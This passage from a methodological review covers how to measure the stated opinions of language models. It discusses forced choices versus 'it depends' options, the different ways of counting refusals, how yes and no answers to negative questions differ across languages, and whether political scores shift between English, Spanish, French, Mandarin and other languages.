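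Evidence also suggests that forced choices are often far from arbitrary. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" to five tests of gender bias and measured the lean among the answers that still took a side. They conclude that the option rarely changed the lean by more than five percentage points. Their figures only partly support this. On three of the tests, the lean changed by at least five points in 8 of 30 cases, and each time it became stronger. On the other two, where models nearly always chose not to answer, it changed that much in 15 of 20 cases and usually became weaker. On one of these two tests, Llama 3.1 70B declined to choose 92 per cent of the time, and its lean among the remaining answers fell from 77 to 33 per cent.

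So if a model fairly often picks a side when it is free not to, its lean when forced to choose seems to be a reasonable guide to those free choices. If it almost never does, its forced answers mainly show what happens when a user insists. These tests concern stereotypes, so the same may not hold for policy questions.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the option not to choose affects the match between models' stated values and their choices. They used 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

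To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority, using five differently worded prompts. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values. A model had to pick one side in the forced version, while in the expanded version it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The researchers ranked the values by how often each one won, ignoring neutral answers, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is negative if one order tends to reverse the other. All requests used temperature 0, so the variation came from the five wordings rather than from repeats.

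When models could stay neutral about the abstract values, they did so in 48.2 to 100 per cent of their answers. The effect on the correlation depended on where the researchers offered the way out:

- With both parts forced, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- With neutral answers allowed only for stated preferences, it rose markedly across models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
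- With neutral answers allowed in both parts, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

The rise supports part of the case against forcing models to choose. Many forced answers about abstract values apparently reflected weak preferences, and removing those answers left a ranking that better matched the models' choices in the dilemmas. But the dilemma choices were also forced, and since the match improved, they must have contained real information about the models' priorities.

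The fall in the correlation in the third condition is weaker evidence that models' words and choices conflict, because some models answered nearly every dilemma neutrally. If a model takes a side in 2 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain to rank 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues therefore call the correlation an unreliable summary in such cases.

The format also affected whether more capable models showed a closer match between stated and revealed preferences. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation between capability and closeness of match was 0.58 when only the stated part allowed neutral answers. It was −0.2 when neither part allowed them and −0.04 when both did, and neither of these two values was distinguishable from zero.

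A yes-or-no study can ask each item twice, once with "it depends" as an option and once without. It can then report the lean of the forced answers separately for items on which the model took a side even when "it depends" was available and items on which it didn't. This doubles the number of requests, but asking only a sample of the items both ways would show whether the two leans differ.

### How to count a refusal

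Researchers first have to identify the refusals, and small technical details can change the count. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models what should be done in situations involving Americans or North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused, on 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones. A search for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe, would have missed 20 of the refusals because they contained a curly one. All 20 were to North Korean prompts, so the ratio of North Korean to American refusals would have fallen from 1.76 to 1.15.

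Kashif and colleagues also recommend a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In a yes-or-no study, these replies contain a usable answer and shouldn't be discarded with the refusals.

The next decision is how to score the refusals. If r is the share of refusals and b is the bias score of the remaining answers, the four simplest options are:

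- leave refusals out: b
- count them as neutral: (1 − r) × b
- count them as no: (1 − r) × b − r
- count them as yes: (1 − r) × b + r

The last two give the lowest and highest possible scores, which are 2r apart. If the model refuses 2 per cent of the questions, the difference is at most 0.04, so the choice hardly matters. Didenko and colleagues had about that many missing answers, and filling them in with the most common answer barely changed how well their rankings agreed.

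When refusals are common, the result can depend on how they are counted. In a Swiss study, Barmettler put 48 referendum questions to Mistral Large in the four national languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. In Romansh, the model refused 42 per cent of the questions, leaving only about 28 answers, of which 82 per cent were yes. Barmettler notes that the yes share would fall to about 48 per cent if refusals counted as no. The table shows all four options, with counts calculated from these percentages.

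| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Yes share | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 82% (23 of 28) | 0.64 |
| Neutral | 48% (23 of 48) | 0.38 |
| No | 48% (23 of 48) | −0.04 |
| Yes | 90% (43 of 48) | 0.79 |

In German, the same model voted yes on only 17 per cent of the questions. Its yes share was therefore higher in Romansh however one treats the refusals, but the gap is 65 percentage points if one leaves them out and 31 if one counts them as no.

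Some of the 42 per cent may not have been refusals, because Barmettler put ambiguous replies and replies several paragraphs long in the same category. Someone who knows the language could settle this by reading a sample of the replies.

An overall refusal rate can also hide large differences between languages and prompts. With only a brief summary of each proposal, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the German questions. It refused 54 per cent in Romansh, and 13 per cent when the prompt contained the full official text. In French and German, Grok instead refused more often with the longer texts.

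A model sometimes refuses one half of a wording pair but answers the other. If it says yes to closing nuclear power stations but refuses the question about keeping them open, researchers can't tell whether the yes reflects its view or a habit of saying yes. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which used paired prompts about international conflicts, reports that Qwen3.5-122B fully refused only one version in 18 per cent of pairs. Researchers should leave both halves of such pairs out of the main score and report one-sided refusals separately.

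Leaving out refusals can also reduce the share of contested questions in a battery, since models tend to refuse sensitive ones. Two models' scores may then be based on quite different sets of questions. A fair comparison needs a second score based only on the questions both models answered.

For each model, language and topic, researchers should publish the percentages of yes, no, neutral, refused and unreadable replies, along with the rule used to sort them. They should also give the main results under all four ways of counting refusals. If the direction of a difference between two models or languages depends on how refusals are counted, the data don't show which of the two leans further towards yes.

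## What yes and no mean in different languages

A model can answer "yes" or "no" as instructed and still leave its opinion unclear. English "yes", Japanese "hai", German "ja" and French "oui" all mean that the speaker agrees when they answer a plain question such as "Do you agree?", but their meanings can be opposite from one language to another when the question contains "not".

### Answering "Do you not agree?"

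Suppose someone who dislikes a plan is asked, "Do you not agree?" A Japanese speaker would normally answer "hai", meaning "that's right, I don't agree". An English speaker could say either "yes" or "no" to mean this. Goodhue and Wagner (2018), in *Intonation, yes and no*, describe the two English words as interchangeable after a negative sentence, since either can convey a positive or a negative reply.

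German and French have a separate word for rejecting a negative. If someone asks in French whether you can't speak English, "si" means that you can. German uses "doch" the same way, but "ja" and "nein" can mean the same thing after a negative. In an example from Meijer, Claus and colleagues, in *Particle responses to negated assertions*, both words confirm a remark that Jim doesn't snore. Four experiments by Claus, Meijer and colleagues, in *Puzzling response particles*, found large differences between individual German speakers in which replies they find acceptable.

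Linguists distinguish two systems for answering negative questions. In a truth-based system, "yes" confirms the negative statement, so "yes" in reply to "Do you not agree?" means "I don't agree". In a polarity-based system, "yes" goes with a positive statement, so the same reply means "I do agree". Holmberg's *How to answer negative questions* surveys about 130 languages and finds the truth-based system in roughly half, including all 16 in the sample that are spoken east of India. European languages mostly use the polarity-based system. English mixes the two. Many speakers accept "yes" to mean "he isn't coming" after "Is he not coming?" but not after "Isn't he coming?"

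What yes or no means also depends on the answer the questioner seems to expect. *A Question-Answering System in Negative Questions of English, French and Japanese* (Kameyama, 2013) gives two Japanese examples. "Hai" means "I can't" in reply to a question meaning "Can't you speak English at all?", but it means "I am" in reply to one meaning "Aren't you hungry?", where the speaker expects a positive answer. English speakers don't always follow the textbook rule either. Nine of 15 accepted "No, I did" as a reply to "Didn't you lift a finger to help him?"

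### How a score can reverse

Take the question "Should the country not close its nuclear power stations?" and a scoring rule that counts yes as support for closing them. Let v be the model's real view, from −1 (keep them open) to +1 (close them), and let q be the share of replies that follow the polarity-based system. If q is the same whichever side the model takes, then:

score = q × v − (1 − q) × v = (2q − 1) × v

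When q is 1, the score is correct. When q is 0, the score has the right size but the wrong sign. When q is 0.5, the score is zero, however strong the view is.

Asking both wordings of a question doesn't solve this. If a model that favors closing the stations uses the truth-based system, it answers "no" to "Should the country not close them?" and "yes" to "Should the country not keep them open?" The scoring rule counts both answers as opposition to closing, so their average is also wrong. Repeating the questions more times would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct it.

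### Reading the same reply twice

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) examines how often this happens in practice, using 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. Huang is the same researcher who separated the effects of word and position in English. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5; OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; Mistral Medium 3.5; and Qwen3.8-27B.

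The questions were about short moral stories, which ranged from acceptable behaviour to clear violations. There were up to 105 stories each in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 each in Korean and French. Of the 105, 85 came from a published set that people had already rated for wrongness. The researchers asked about each story in several forms, including plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). They asked each form once with "wrong" and once with "right".

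The researchers also varied how the model had to answer. It could answer freely in a sentence, write a sentence that began with yes or no, or choose a letter that stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did." The sentences that began with yes or no were the most useful for this purpose because the researchers could score each one in two ways. They first applied a fixed rule to the first word alone, counting yes, "doch" and "si" as support for the term in the question. They then used Claude Sonnet 5 to classify the meaning of the whole sentence.

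Among replies that took a side, the first word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3 per cent after plain questions and 31.3 per cent after negative questions.

Some of these conflicts could be errors by the judge, so the researchers had three Claude configurations recheck a sample at high reasoning effort. They agreed with the sentence judgement in 93 to 96 per cent of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain ones. The real rate for plain questions is therefore probably closer to half of the measured 3.3 per cent, while the rate for negative questions needs little correction. Native readers also agreed with the judge on 95.5 per cent of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese. No native readers checked the Korean or French replies.

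The conflicts also changed the overall results. For each model in each language, Huang and colleagues listed the scores on all the stories twice, once based on the first word of each reply and once on the whole sentence. The median correlation between the two lists was 0.99 after plain questions but only 0.67 after negative ones. For some combinations of model and language, the correlation after negative questions was below zero, so scoring by the first word put the stories in roughly the reverse order.

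The models were mostly making the same judgements but using "yes" differently. When sentences had to begin with yes or no after a negative question, their profiles still correlated at 0.94 with those from free sentences. Free sentences also matched the published wrongness ratings equally well after plain and negative questions, with an average correlation of 0.63, while the correlation for first words fell from 0.60 after plain questions to 0.25 after negative ones.

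### The wording matters as much as the language

The table shows the average share of replies that followed the polarity-based system (q in the formula above). The English phrases stand for similar constructions in the other languages. Japanese had no equivalent of the second phrase.

| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not oppose it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
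| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | – | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Suppose a model holds the same view of 0.8 in English and Chinese. With the figures for "Wasn't it wrong?", its expected score is 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.75 in English and −0.58 × 0.8 = −0.46 in Chinese. A researcher who scored answers by their first word would wrongly report a large difference of opinion between the two languages. The calculation is approximate, because some models tend to begin with the same word whichever side they take, which makes q depend on the view.

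A correction for each language wouldn't work, since English alone ranges from 0.99 to 0.22. The models also differ. For "Do you not agree?" and similar English questions, the share ran from 0.01 in one model to 0.50 in another. When asked in Japanese whether they did not oppose an act, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Qwen mostly followed the polarity-based system, while Haiku 4.5, Luna and Mistral mostly followed the truth-based one.

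The high Japanese figure for "Don't you think it was wrong?" fits Kameyama's account if the question leads the listener to expect agreement, even though Japanese usually counts as a truth-based language. Huang and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, so it is still unknown whether the models answer as Japanese speakers would.

### A lean towards "no" on plain questions

Plain questions avoid the reversal but not the answer habits. The models leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The average lean was −0.11, which Huang and colleagues calculate as half the difference between the two wordings. Model averages ranged from −0.05 for Luna and Sol to −0.19 for Qwen. On the scale this report has used for habits, the overall average is −0.22, or about 39 per cent yes and 61 per cent no.

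The particular combination of model and language accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between the 48 figures, so subtracting one figure for the model and another for the language would leave much of the tendency to answer yes or no in place. The tendency also depends on the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards yes on the English dilemmas that Huang used, and towards no on these stories.

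Braun's older results for English, German and Polish vary just as much. Treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions in each language as a wording pair gives the following habits, where positive numbers mean a lean towards yes.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
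| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

All five models leaned towards yes in Polish, where Braun saw no clear pattern. But the results don't isolate the effect of language, because each language had its own legal texts, tasks and prompts. In Polish, the "agree" question uses the informal "you", whereas its counterpart formally addresses a man and asks whether he *denies* that the clause is abusive. The German prompt told the model to imagine it was a lawyer.

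Braun also tested "Don't you agree?" and warned that a yes to it is ambiguous. In English, all five models said yes to it 4 to 8 percentage points more often than to "Do you agree?" In German, Gemma 2's share of yeses fell from 80 to 45 per cent, while in Polish, Mistral Small's rose from 30 to 63 per cent. Because nearly all the replies were a single word, there is no way to tell whether the models changed their verdicts on the contracts or only their use of yes.

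### Why did GPT-4o mini say yes in Japanese?

In the study by Hirose and Uchida, GPT-4o mini often said yes to both halves of a split question in Japanese. The meaning of "hai" probably doesn't explain this, because the questions in the published English list are plainly worded, and "hai" affirms a plain question just as "yes" does. It could matter only if the Japanese versions were negative questions, which seems unlikely for comparisons such as whether wind power is better than solar power.

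The other results are also evidence against the idea that something else about Japanese encourages models to say yes. Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to answer no to the same Japanese questions. All eight of the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested also leaned towards no on plain questions in Japanese. Two of these were OpenAI models, but GPT-4o mini wasn't included, and models may have different habits when answering about moral stories than when answering general debate questions.

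The tendency to answer yes is best described as specific to one model in one language. It may come from the Japanese text or the human judgements that OpenAI used in training, but no published test distinguishes between these possibilities.

### Recognising a model in another language

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's opinions carry over between languages even though answer habits vary so much. They used the replies to plain questions in which a letter stood for a complete statement. They ignored the names of the 48 profiles and looked for the closest match to each.

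All models condemn the worst acts, so any two profiles look fairly similar. To remove this shared pattern, the researchers subtracted the eight models' average score on each story in each language, and then each model's own average. For example, if the models average 0.60 on a story in Japanese and Opus 5 scores 0.75, the first step leaves 0.15. The remaining numbers show which stories a model judges unusually strictly or leniently.

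For 39 of the 48 profiles, the closest match came from the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. Sol was the easiest to recognise, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.97 between its languages, while Qwen's ranged from 0.14 to 0.50.

With free sentences, only 15 of the 48 profiles matched the same model. This may be because free sentences give less detailed scores. On 81 per cent of the stories, all of a model's scored replies in a given language favoured the same side, compared with 49 per cent for the lettered statements. This leaves fewer small differences by which to recognise a model. Alternatively, a model may be recognisable partly by how it handles lettered options, rather than by its judgements of the stories. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

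The matching also can't show that language has no effect. If all eight models became stricter in Japanese, subtracting the Japanese average would remove that change before the comparison. Other figures suggest that such shared changes were small. Without the subtraction, a model's score on a story differed by an average of 0.10 between languages (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the scores of two models in the same language differed by 0.15. In the four languages with the most stories, differences between models accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in average scores.

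There is good evidence that a model keeps a distinctive pattern of moral judgements when the language changes, at least when it chooses between written statements. The evidence is weaker for political opinions, which the stories didn't cover. Huang and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show that the model stores one set of opinions independently of language.

### Rules for wording the questions

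**Questions should avoid negatives in every language.** A reversed item should use an opposite verb instead of "not", asking whether the country should "keep the power stations open" rather than "not close" them. Someone who reads the language should check that the translator hasn't turned a plain question into a negative one. If a study already contains negative questions, the meaning of one-word answers to them can't be recovered. Asking a sample of the questions again and letting the model answer in full sentences would at least show what its "yes" means.

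Yes-or-no questions are still usable if every item is asked in both wordings and the model's habit of favoring yes or no is reported alongside its views. Across both wordings, the profiles from yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.92 with those from free sentences and 0.93 with those from lettered statements.

Where possible, it is better to offer complete statements as answers than yes and no. The model could choose between "A: The country should close its nuclear power stations" and "B: The country should keep its nuclear power stations open". The answer then doesn't depend on how a language uses yes, and even adding a "not" to the question barely changed the profiles (0.95).

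Offering models two statements to choose from, instead of "yes" and "no", doesn't remove every habit in how they answer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, models tended to choose the statement that repeated the key word of the question, by 0.08 on average and by 0.20 for Mistral, and they slightly favoured whichever statement came second. Each item therefore needs both wordings of the question and both orders of the statements, which makes four versions, the same number as for yes and no. Letters that stand for "yes" and "no" are a poor substitute for statements, because Huang and colleagues found that they don't remove a model's preference for affirming.

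## Comparing languages without mistaking translation for opinion

A model that answers the same item differently in English and French hasn't necessarily changed its opinion. The French translation may differ slightly in meaning, or the model may be nearly undecided and have answered differently by chance. "Yes" and "no" can also change meaning between languages, so items should be plain questions.

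### Three sources of a difference

The gap between an item's scores in two languages has three possible parts:

difference = language effect + translation effect + chance

A language effect is a change in a model's answers caused by the language itself when the meaning is the same. For example, the model's French training text might have been written by people with different politics from those who wrote its English text. A translation effect is a change caused by a translation that alters the meaning or tone. If "The rich are too highly taxed" becomes "The rich are crushed by taxes", a model may well agree less often even if its opinion is the same. Repeating the questions more times reduces random variation in the answers, but neither of these effects.

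Even a language effect needn't be a change of opinion, because a model may simply agree more readily in one language than in another.

Survey researchers use the term measurement invariance for the condition that an item measures the same thing in the same way in each language. They often describe an answer like this:

answer = a + k × view + chance

Here a is how easy the item is to agree with, whatever the respondent's view, and k is how strongly the answer depends on that view. Invariance requires both to be the same in every language. Suppose k is 0.8 in both languages, but a is 0 in English and −0.3 in French because the French wording is harsher. A respondent whose view is 0.5 in both languages then scores 0.4 in English and 0.1 in French.

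In surveys of people, researchers can estimate a and k from the answers of thousands of respondents with different views. A study of five models has only five respondents, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't attempt the full test. Instead, they check whether their conclusions hold with a new translation, a new wording and a different questionnaire.

### Five models in English, Spanish and French

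The three economists gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, in the official English, Spanish and French versions, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. The models answered with a number for one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The economists ran each statement four times per model and language at a temperature of 0.5, and got 3,711 usable answers out of a planned 3,720.

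All five models scored as economically left-wing in every language, and 14 of the 15 placements were on the libertarian side of the social axis. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which had a social score of 0.31, compared with −3.87 in English. Its economic score was −0.87 in French and −5.65 in English.

To measure such shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare each statement with its own translation and drop it if the model gave no valid answer in one of the two languages. For the economic axis, the formula is:

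shift = sum over statements of (average points in French − average points in English) ÷ 8

The points are the compass's scores for each answer, averaged over the four repeats. They are divided by 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social axis to convert them to the compass scale. Suppose a statement is worth 5 points for "disagree" and 0 for "agree". If a model disagrees in all four English repeats but in only one French repeat, its averages are 5 and 1.25. Switching from English to French then moves the model by (1.25 − 5) ÷ 8 = −0.47 points, a shift to the left, on that statement alone.

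For GPT-5.2, the differences on the 18 economic statements add up to −13.75 points. Dividing by 8 gives −1.719, the change from its English score of −5.714 to its French score of −7.433.

They then check whether a few statements produced the shift. They draw 18 statements at random from the 18, with repeats allowed, recalculate the shift, and do this 10,000 times. For GPT-5.2, 95 per cent of the results were between −3.13 and −0.50, so the leftward shift doesn't depend on one or two statements.

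To test whether chance could explain the shift, they also calculate it separately for each of the four repeats. The standard deviation across the repeats was 0.44, so the standard error of the average is 0.22. The average shift is nearly eight times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a translation that altered the tone of many statements would pass both checks.

Of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), 13 were robust to the choice of statements, meaning that the 90 per cent interval excluded zero. GPT-3.5 accounted for five of these and Qwen-2.5 for none. A change of language did not move all the models in the same direction. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the economic right and Mistral Large 1.7 points to the left. Versions from the same company also differed. From English to French, the economic shift was +4.8 for GPT-3.5, −0.9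 for GPT-4o and −1.7 for GPT-5.2.

### Changing the translation, the wording and the test

Levy Yeyati and colleagues next retranslated the English original into Spanish and French with DeepL, a machine translation service. In the new Spanish version, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official wording. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Most of the robust shifts therefore don't come from the particular wording of the official translations.

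They also report that the shifts under the two translations correlate at 0.94 or higher. This overstates the agreement, because each correlation covers only five models and one of them, GPT-3.5, is an outlier. Without it, the correlation for the economic axis falls from 0.94 to about 0.79 in the Spanish–English comparison, and from above 0.98 to about 0.85 in the French–English one. Both shifts are also measured against the same English answers, so chance variation in those answers moves both shifts in the same direction.

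Before examining any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues separately audited the English and official Spanish versions for changes of meaning and flagged ten of the 62 statements. These produced 17 per cent of the total movement on the economic axis and 22 per cent on the social axis, close to the 16 per cent expected from ten typical statements. Removing them didn't change the direction of any robust Spanish–English shift. The size of the shifts is less certain, because five statements produced 57 per cent of the economic movement and some of the statements that moved most differ in substance between the two versions.

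Rewording had a larger effect. The researchers reworded the statements by having DeepL translate all three versions into German and back. The table compares some of the shifts from English under the three sets of questionnaires.

| Model, language and axis | Official version | Second translation | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, French, economic | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
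| GPT-4o, Spanish, economic | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish, economic | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Mistral Large, French, social | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |

With the reworded statements, four of the five models were clearly further left in Spanish than in English on the economic axis, but with the official statements, only Mistral Large was. Much of the change probably came from rewording the English statements, which moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. The English wording is as arbitrary as the wording of the translations, though researchers tend to treat it as a fixed reference and worry only about the translations.

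A different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also showed differences between languages, but not the same ones. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all moved to the economic left in Spanish, while GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right. Only Mistral Large moved left in Spanish on both tests.

The rest of the prompt also affects the scores. An earlier version of the work, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), averaged scores over six prompts, five of which gave the model an Argentine political identity such as "peronista" or "libertario". GPT-4o's English economic score was −1.86 in that version and −5.68 in the later one, which used no identity. The identities also changed how scores shifted between languages. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shift without an identity, but it had one under four of the five identities.

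### How many rankings really reverse?

Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reverse between English and another language. Two unrelated rankings of five models would disagree on five pairs on average. But some of the models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were 0.064 points apart on the English social axis, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that the order of such a pair could change from one run to the next.

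Their published variances allow a rough test of each reversal. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of two models' scores over the four repeats, the standard error of the gap between the models is:

standard error = √((v₁ + v₂) ÷ 4)

For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the variances are 0.030 and 0.144, so the standard error is 0.21, over three times the gap. The last column below counts the reversals in which the gap was at least two standard errors in both languages.

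| Compared with English | Axis | Pairs reversed | Clear in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Economic | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| Spanish | Social | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| French | Economic | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| French | Social | 5 of 10 | 4 |

By this test, nine of the 17 reversals are clear and the other eight could be noise. Four repeats give only a rough estimate of variance, so the count of nine could easily change by one or two. Seven of the nine involve Mistral Large, which was the least left-wing of the five models on the English economic axis and the most left-wing on the Spanish one.

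The number of reversals also depends on which models are in the study. On the economic axis in English, two models were 0.58 points apart on average, while switching to Spanish moved a model by an average of 0.80 points. When models are this close together, a modest shift can reorder them. A strongly conservative model would probably have stayed furthest right in all three languages.

### Five Western languages with almost no differences

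Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached a very different result. They used 239 statements from European voting advice tools, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and sampled 30 answers to each version of the prompt. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for whether answers stayed stable when the wording changed. These were GPT-3.5 and five open models, the largest being Mixtral 8x7B and Command R 35B.

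Overall, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. Across models, language had a significant effect in only one of eight policy areas, environmental protection, which received more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When Weeber and colleagues tested models individually, three showed significant differences between languages on environmental protection or the welfare state. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

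Similar answers could still come from separate biases in each language that happen to match. To test this, the researchers trained two of the models towards left-wing or right-wing views using only English party manifestos. The answers then moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. If the biases were separate, only the English answers should have moved.

This is good evidence that a newly trained opinion carries over between related languages. It doesn't show that a commercial model starts out with the same opinions in each language, because shifting opinions equally in all of them preserves any existing differences.

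### Larger differences across more languages

Studies of more languages usually report larger differences, although several of their measures have problems. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues tested seven open models on the official versions of the Political Compass in 14 languages. They presented each statement with 11 different introductions, much as Röttger and colleagues had done in English, and calculated a compass score for each introduction.

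Larger models scored further toward the libertarian left, especially in English. This trend was often weaker or absent in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. The table shows how many of the 91 possible pairs of the fourteen languages had significantly different scores in two of the model families.

| Model | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49 | 31 |
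| Qwen3 32B | 43 | 33 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 28 | 36 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 53 | 44 |

Gurgurov and colleagues take the higher counts as a sign that larger models have more finely differentiated politics across languages. But they also describe nearly all the languages as collapsing into a tight cluster in the larger Aya model. A model can show more significant differences even when its languages are close together, because significance depends on how much the introduction affects the score. If the 11 scores in each language are almost identical, even a tiny gap between two languages is significant. The counts therefore don't show that the differences between languages grew.

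Missing answers may explain some of the Persian results. Aya Expanse 32B gave far more unusable replies in Persian than in English (24.8 against 0.7, which the paper labels as counts in one place and percentages in another). The compass formula starts at 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis before adding any points. If missing answers add no points, they shift a left-libertarian model's scores to the right and towards authoritarianism.

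*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) tested 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and sometimes also told the model which nationality it had. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count 33 languages in the study and report that changing the language spread a model's scores about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality it was given. But the statements were machine-translated, so some of that spread may come from translation errors. The smaller models' scores varied less, which isn't necessarily a good sign, because the scores of a model that gives much the same answer to every statement would also vary little.

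Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) reuse the same translated statements in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They describe the statements as human translations, but two other teams describe them as machine translations. The models answered in two or three sentences, and a classifier judged how strongly each reply agreed or disagreed. On a scale from −10 to +10, the averages were −1.10 in English, −0.76 in Italian, −0.71 in German, −0.15 in French and −0.03 in Spanish, with overlapping intervals. The extremes were −2.49 in Portuguese and +2.62 in Zulu.

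Nadeem and colleagues read positive averages as right-wing or authoritarian. But their printed formula counts agreement as positive and disagreement as negative, whichever side the statement favours. If the averages use that formula unchanged, the Zulu result shows only that the model agreed more often in Zulu. The classifier may also be less accurate in languages with little training text.

### Human translations and a values survey

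Translation effects should be smaller when the questions were translated by people and have been used in real surveys. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used questions from the 2017 European Values Study in English, Czech, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They tested more than 30 open models on ten questions with five answer options, and the seven most consistent models on another 14 questions.

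Each question appeared in 720 versions per language, and 5,760 in total, covering all 120 possible orders of the answers, letters or numbers as labels, and three endings for the prompt. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose its most common answer in only 59 per cent of the versions on average, or 77 per cent when "strongly agree" counts as "agree" and "strongly disagree" as "disagree". A difference between one German prompt and one French prompt could therefore come from the answer order rather than the language.

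The models that passed this screening gave language-specific answers only on certain questions. Consistency also varied widely by subject. Labat and colleagues use entropy to measure how scattered the answers are. It is 0 if every version of a question gets the same answer and about 1.58 if the answers split evenly between agree, neutral and disagree. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11 on a question about taxes for the environment and 0.19 on whether same-sex couples make good parents, but 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure. An average over all the questions would hide which answers are stable and which are not.

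### English and Mandarin

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared two languages whose speakers mostly live under very different political systems. They asked eight models 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader. Native speakers checked the Mandarin translations. The average answers are on a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

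All eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English, a result the researchers emphasise, but most also became more favourable to democratic leaders. The table gives the change from English to Mandarin, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 |
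| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Ministral 8B | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Average | +0.17 | +0.10 |

A general tendency to choose favourable answers in Mandarin would raise both columns equally, so only the difference between them, about 0.06 on average, is specific to authoritarian leaders. The difference is clearest in DeepSeek V3 and absent in Gemini and Grok. The figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because both models often refused to answer.

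The same problem affects the F-scale, a test of authoritarian attitudes from 1950 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, four of them significantly. But the score is the average agreement with 30 statements, so a model that agrees more readily in Mandarin looks more authoritarian.

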